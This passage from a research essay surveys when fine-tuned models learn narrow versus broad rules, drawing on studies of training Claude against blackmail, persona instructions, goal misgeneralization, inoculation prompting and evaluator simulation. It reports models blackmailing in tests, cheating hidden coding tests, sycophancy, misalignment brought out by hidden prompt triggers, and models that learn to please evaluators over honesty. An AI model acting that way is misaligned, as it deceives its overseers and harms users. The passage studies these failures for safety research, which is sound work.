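Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, shows the same pattern. It almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

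An lgg learner would also have kept the extra condition, since every transcript in the training set met it. Another set of examples counts against this explanation. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers carefully, in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. The model never faces a dilemma itself, and all the examples are conversations, whereas the test dilemmas require the model to act on its own.

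An lgg of these examples would require a user who wants advice, so it would not cover blackmail. But training on this set was as effective against misaligned actions as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did best in the audits. Training on one kind of situation therefore had a narrow result in one case and a broad result in the other.

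The difference came partly from a final step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The questions were the same with or without the rewriting, so the variety of situations in the training set can't explain the improvement it brought. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers taught the model why some actions are better than others, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

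They also offer a reason for the original failure. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, without the software tools that models use when they act on their own. In situations this training did not cover, a model may fall back on patterns from its pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous machines. In support of this, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, so its good behaviour had come to depend partly on the name.

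Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character still often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The advice data clearly contradict the idea that bad behaviour spreads and good behaviour doesn't. The experiments also started from different points. A few harmful examples can disturb safety training that already covers many subjects, while Anthropic's researchers were trying to extend good behaviour to situations where the model had never learned it reliably.

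### Which variables predict breadth

The best evidence for a variable that predicts breadth before training comes from work on the instructions at the start of a prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two base models under 15 instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of a particular character. Each fine-tuning run taught one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' mistakes, or writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. This produced 120 fine-tuned models.

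For each one, they measured the narrowness of the learned rule as the rate of the behaviour under the training instruction minus its average rate under other instructions. If a model mentioned goblins in 90% of its answers under the training instruction and 30% on average under the others, the narrowness would be 60 points. A model that mentioned goblins equally often under every instruction would score zero.

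Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each instruction moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model under each instruction and averaged the activity at the last position of the input. The model tended to learn a narrower rule when fine-tuned under an instruction that moved its activity further, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

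All 15 instructions produce the same pair of candidate rules, one with the instruction as a condition and one without it. The ordering is therefore the same for every instruction, although the results varied widely. Distance from the default seems closer to what Hermann and colleagues called availability. If an instruction hardly changes a network's internal activity, the network has little to use as a condition, and the behaviour spreads to prompts without the instruction.

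Zhao and colleagues tested whether the distance itself matters by changing it. They took an instruction to be playful and first trained the model to answer under it much as it would with no instruction. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the model new behaviours under the same instruction:

| Behaviour taught | Narrowness without the first step | Narrowness with the first step |
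|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

All three behaviours became broader, though the goblins remained mostly tied to the instruction. Distance evidently isn't the only factor. The first step also involved extra training, which might have had its own effects. When the researchers instead trained the playful instruction to resemble other characters, the results usually fell between the two columns.

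Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. Fine-tuning also tended to change the model's responses to test and training questions in more similar ways when the questions' internal representations overlapped more.

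This kind of overlap measures similarity, not generality. Medicine is as similar to cooking as cooking is to medicine, but generality is asymmetric, since a rule about all advice is more general than a rule about medical advice. A model that generalized purely by similarity would misbehave less and less as questions moved further from medicine, without ever adopting a rule with a definite boundary. Mukherjee and colleagues' intermediate slopes fit such a model, but they would also fit one that sometimes follows the broad rule and sometimes the narrow one.

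Earlier training can change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on the same examples. The examples were consistent with two sets of values, and the documents determined which set a model adopted.

None of these experiments varied generality alone. To do that, researchers could train models on harmful advice about heart disease and measure how much the harmful behavior spreads to the rest of medicine, then to advice of every kind, and then to tasks that involve no advice. Each level corresponds to a more general rule, with one condition fewer. The levels would also need to be matched for how similar their tasks are to the training questions and how readily the model represents each condition. Otherwise, a model might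 stop at "all of medicine" because medicine is a familiar category rather than because of that rule's place in the generality ordering.

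## Training examples that tell the rules apart

Designers who can't predict which rule a learner will adopt can still add training examples that the unintended rules get wrong. For this they need conflict inputs with correct labels. The coin example has two conflict inputs, and either label on either input removes two of the four rules:

| Conflict input | Label | Rules removed | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
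| coin away from the right end | yes | right end, both | coin, either |
| coin away from the right end | no | coin, either | right end, both |
| right end without coin | yes | coin, both | right end, either |
| right end without coin | no | right end, either | coin, both |

Whichever label the first input gets, the second input decides between the two rules that remain. Two labelled inputs therefore always settle the choice.

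If one rule is more general than another, the only inputs that separate them are those that the more general rule accepts and the other rejects. To separate "coin" from "both", designers must show a coin away from the right end. "Coin" and "right end" are incomparable, so either a coin away from the right end or the right end without a coin separates them.

### Near misses and halving

Patrick Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* (1970) describes programs that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. For Winston, a *near miss* is a negative example that differs from the intended concept in only one way. Two upright blocks with a third lying across them form an arch. If the uprights touch, the scene is a near miss, and a learner can infer that an arch needs a gap between them. In *Lecture 15*, a recorded university lecture, Winston presents this as one-shot learning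 because a single example can change the learner's description.

Near misses work especially well when the intended rule is a conjunction. Suppose a positive example has n features and the rule requires some unknown subset of them, which leaves 2^n candidates. If we remove one feature from the example, the half of the candidates that require that feature reject the result and the other half accept it, so the correct label eliminates half of them. After n such examples, one for each feature, only one candidate remains.

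No other choice of examples could guarantee an answer sooner. A yes/no label can at best halve the number of candidates, so N rules need at least log₂ N labels, or 20 for a million rules. The *halving strategy* is to ask about the input that splits the surviving rules most evenly. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, applied it to finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. If p is the share of candidates on the smaller side of the split, and all are equally probable, the expected information from a test is

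```
−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)
```

This is one bit for an even split. If we removed two features from the positive example at once, only a quarter of the conjunctions would accept the resulting example, and its label would provide 0.81 bits of information on average.

Sometimes no input splits the candidates evenly. If each of 32 candidates accepts a different unseen input and rejects the others, a "no" label removes only one candidate, and the learner may need 31 labels instead of five.

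Choosing examples that halve the remaining rules also saves no labels when the learner may use every possible rule. With ten features and 24 unseen combinations, for example, halving takes 24 labels, one for every unseen combination. The saving comes from a language bias, such as allowing only conjunctions. Zhou and colleagues gave a transformer a 20-bit task consistent with 32 conjunctions, and telling these apart takes only five labels, one for each bit that never varied.

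Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, counted labels for systems in which a network recognizes symbols and logical constraints check the results. In one example, a network must assign a different digit from 0 to 3 to each of four kinds of image. The only constraints are that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight assignments fit. Labeling the first image as 0 leaves two of them, and also labeling the second as 1 leaves one.

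Each label here has four possible values, so the lower bound is log₄ 8, rounded up to 2. In the worst case, someone has to label every image on which the candidates disagree. Even checking whether the intended assignment is already the only one that satisfies the constraints is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

### How many separating levels an agent needs

A level with the coin in the middle contains both conflict inputs from the coin example. One such level with every place labelled would be enough for an ILP system that accepts only consistent rules, but neural networks need far more.

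Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. When the share was 2%, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often. Larger shares reduced this failure further.

The maze agents were harder to correct. The researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents went to the cheese more often as the region grew, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Many of those levels may have done little to distinguish the two rules, since a mouse heading for the corner would soon have come near the cheese.

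One counterexample permanently removes a clause from the version space, but one separating level hardly changes the average return that standard training maximizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few separating levels may not be enough. They scale the return to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the unintended goal everywhere does as well as possible on all training levels except the share α that penalizes this. It loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one.

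Their alternative is to minimize the largest *expected regret*. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and its own. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose largest expected regret is within ε of zero has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those it meets after training. An agent that ignored displaced cheese could not meet this standard, because the adversary would keep choosing levels where the cheese is displaced.

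The guarantee depends on finding the worst levels. In the experiments, one adversary kept a store of high-regret levels and replayed them. Another, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the levels in its store. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%:

- Standard training needed about 10% in the maze with cheese in the corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the maze with cheese on a dish.
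- With cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked below that.
- ACCEL worked at every share tested, in all three environments, when it could calculate regret exactly.

Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve each level, and such programs are rarely available outside small games. The usual substitute compares the agent's current return with the highest return achieved so far on that level. In Keys and Chests, using this estimate made ACCEL do worse than standard training. Levels with few chests rarely yield a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated the regret in these levels, which were the ones that mattered.

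When the share of separating levels was zero, the adversary had none to replay, and the edits in the main experiments could not create any. With edits that could create separating levels, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the share was zero.

This method requires a level generator or editor that can produce the separating levels, and a reward that is correct in them. Designers don't need to know the unintended goal in advance.

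### Keeping several rules and choosing later

Another approach trains several predictors that fit the same data in different ways, then collects labels to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of telling cows from camels when every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One predictor could classify by the animal and another by the background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which one is right.

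The researchers' network has several output layers, or heads, on top of shared layers. Training fits each head to the labelled examples and penalizes *mutual information* between the heads' predictions on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. Mutual information measures how much can be inferred about one head's prediction from another's. The researchers then label the inputs on which the heads differ most and keep the head that gets most of them right.

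They penalize mutual information instead of simply rewarding disagreement because two heads that always give opposite answers would be using the same feature.

Lee and colleagues don't discuss how this choice affects generality. Suppose the unlabelled set contains the four combinations of coin and right end equally often. The answers of "coin" and "right end" are then independent, so they share 0 bits. "Both" and "either" share 0.12 bits, and "coin" and "both" share 0.31. Two heads would therefore tend towards "coin" and "right end", and neither would be right if the designers intended "both".

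The same is true of other comparable rules. The more general rule accepts every example that the more specific one accepts, so their answers can't be independent unless one of them always gives the same answer. The penalty therefore favours incomparable rules. More heads can cover more of the possibilities. In a simple task with points on a plane, 20 heads together spanned the straight-line boundaries that fit the data.

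The unlabelled inputs matter too. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the *spurious ratio* as the share of these inputs on which an unintended rule agrees with the true one. If the ratio is 1, the unlabelled set contains no conflict inputs for that rule. If the set contains only conflict inputs for "right end", the ratio is 0. "Coin" and "right end" then always give opposite answers, and Lee and colleagues' penalty would push the heads away from this pair.

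The method worked well on several image tasks. In one, every training picture showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Lee and colleagues measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, and their two-headed network scored 82.4%. Using four labels to choose a head, the two-headed network did better than two other methods that used 128 labels for further training.

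It also reached over 75% accuracy on the pictures that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle, where standard training did no better than chance. One label was enough to choose the head for these pictures. The researchers could also choose it without a new label, by checking which part of a training picture each head relied on.

Results were weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where accuracy on the hardest group was 55%. An older method reached 81% when researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 41% without them.

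Later work keeps more than one head in use. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) gives more weight to the heads that do well on a few labelled examples from the new task, without retraining the network. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies tasks in which an input can have several right answers, and looks for predictions with small error under all the remaining candidates. For example, a mouse that eats the cheese on its way to the corner satisfies both "cheese" and "corner". But if each candidate allows only one answer for an input and those answers differ, no prediction can satisfy them all.

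A learner that chooses its questions from a fixed pool also depends on what the pool contains. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes a standard algorithm from 1994 that asks for labels only where the surviving hypotheses disagree. If one input in 10,000 is a conflict input, a random pool of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one. A designer who can build inputs can create a conflict input directly, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

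### Labels from known symmetries

Designers can sometimes label new inputs without extra work because they know a change shouldn't affect the answer. Helff and colleagues renamed trains and kept their original labels, which excluded rules that name individual trains.

CoinRun has a similar symmetry. If designers mirrored half the levels, the coin would be at the left end in those levels and would still be the goal. This would rule out "right end" and "both", but not "the end farthest from the start", which fits the mirrored levels as well as the originals.

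### Attaching a condition to an unwanted rule

Designers may be unable to remove an unwanted behaviour from the training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, leave the examples as they are and add an instruction that asks for the behaviour. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they began each training prompt with "You always speak in Spanish." The two rules for Spanish are then

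```
broad:   spanish(Q).
narrow:  spanish(Q) :- told_to_speak_spanish(Q).
```

Both rules fit the inoculated examples. If those examples had lacked the instruction, the narrow rule would have covered none of them. When the researchers tested the model without the instruction, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals had the opposite effect.

As with the harmful medical advice, an lgg learner would adopt the narrow rule here, and a search for the shortest clause would return the broad one. Tan and colleagues instead suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour elsewhere. In ILP terms, the narrow rule is already in the background knowledge.

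One of their experiments supports this. Instructions that relied on an invented association, such as a character called Bob who speaks Spanish, worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the association.

Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on three data sets, including insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples. A similar-looking instruction, which was about writing code but didn't mention errors, had no such effect.

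But the model has still learned the unwanted rule, along with its condition. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment, though they hadn't used it in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that even prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could do this if they had a similar form. The effect was smaller, but not zero, when the models trained on answers they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning.

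The same thing happened when Dubiński and colleagues added harmless examples instead of an instruction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes and contained poison. The rest were safe and contained no fish. At least two rules fit these recipes:

```
harm(Q) :- recipe(Q), fish(Q).
harm(Q) :- fish(Q).
```

The safe recipes exclude the broadest rule, `harm(Q)`, but a rule can fit them without the condition `recipe(Q)`. A general-to-specific search would therefore leave that condition out. The model sometimes behaved as if it had left it out too, and had stretched "fish" to cover anything to do with the sea. It gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about being bored on a road trip.

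Standard tests can miss this misalignment. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, with insecure code making up as much as 90% of the examples. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. But when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the model trained on the 90% mixture gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove the effect in models first trained only on insecure code.

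The missing examples are again near misses, such as a harmless answer to a question about fishing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests this kind of remedy by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. Designers still have to find the other triggers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), phrases such as "quarantine mode" increased misalignment although they only resembled the prompt from training. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that produced internal activity closer to the inoculation context brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, which gives designers some help in finding triggers.

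*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) attaches a condition that describes the evaluator. The model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Its reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If the rewards for accepting were spread evenly over that range, accepting every wrong answer would give the same average reward as rejecting them all. Telling the model how suggestible each evaluator was removed this tie, because rejecting wrong answers gave a higher reward with any evaluator whose reward for accepting them was below 1.

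They then tested the model with a new description, of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. Across nine training runs, it accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. In six of the runs the model learned to respond to the description, and in the other three it remained as sycophantic as before.

### When nobody can supply the label

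Counting how many labels are needed to tell rules apart requires a list of candidate rules. Two labels are enough to tell the four coin rules apart, but not to rule out unlisted rules about a wall or a background colour. A search for high-regret levels can find some of these rules without a list, if the generator can produce a level where they fail.

In other cases, designers can produce the separating input but can't label it. Friedl and colleagues study this problem for AI systems that may know more than the people who train them. Suppose a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Two rules fit if the engineer makes no mistakes during training:

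```
honest:     accept(C) :- believed_correct(C).
simulator:  accept(C) :- engineer_would_accept(C).
```

The conflict inputs include programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer would label such a program correct, so adding it to the training set would give the learner an example that contradicts the honest rule.

Friedl and colleagues prove a version of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This second result, like their result on ambiguous goals, assumes that the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others.

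The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour. The result therefore does not cover methods that examine a model's internal activity. It also does not cover changes in what people can check. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle confirmed it with a telescope in 1846. A better instrument can turn an input that nobody could label into a training example, although Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.
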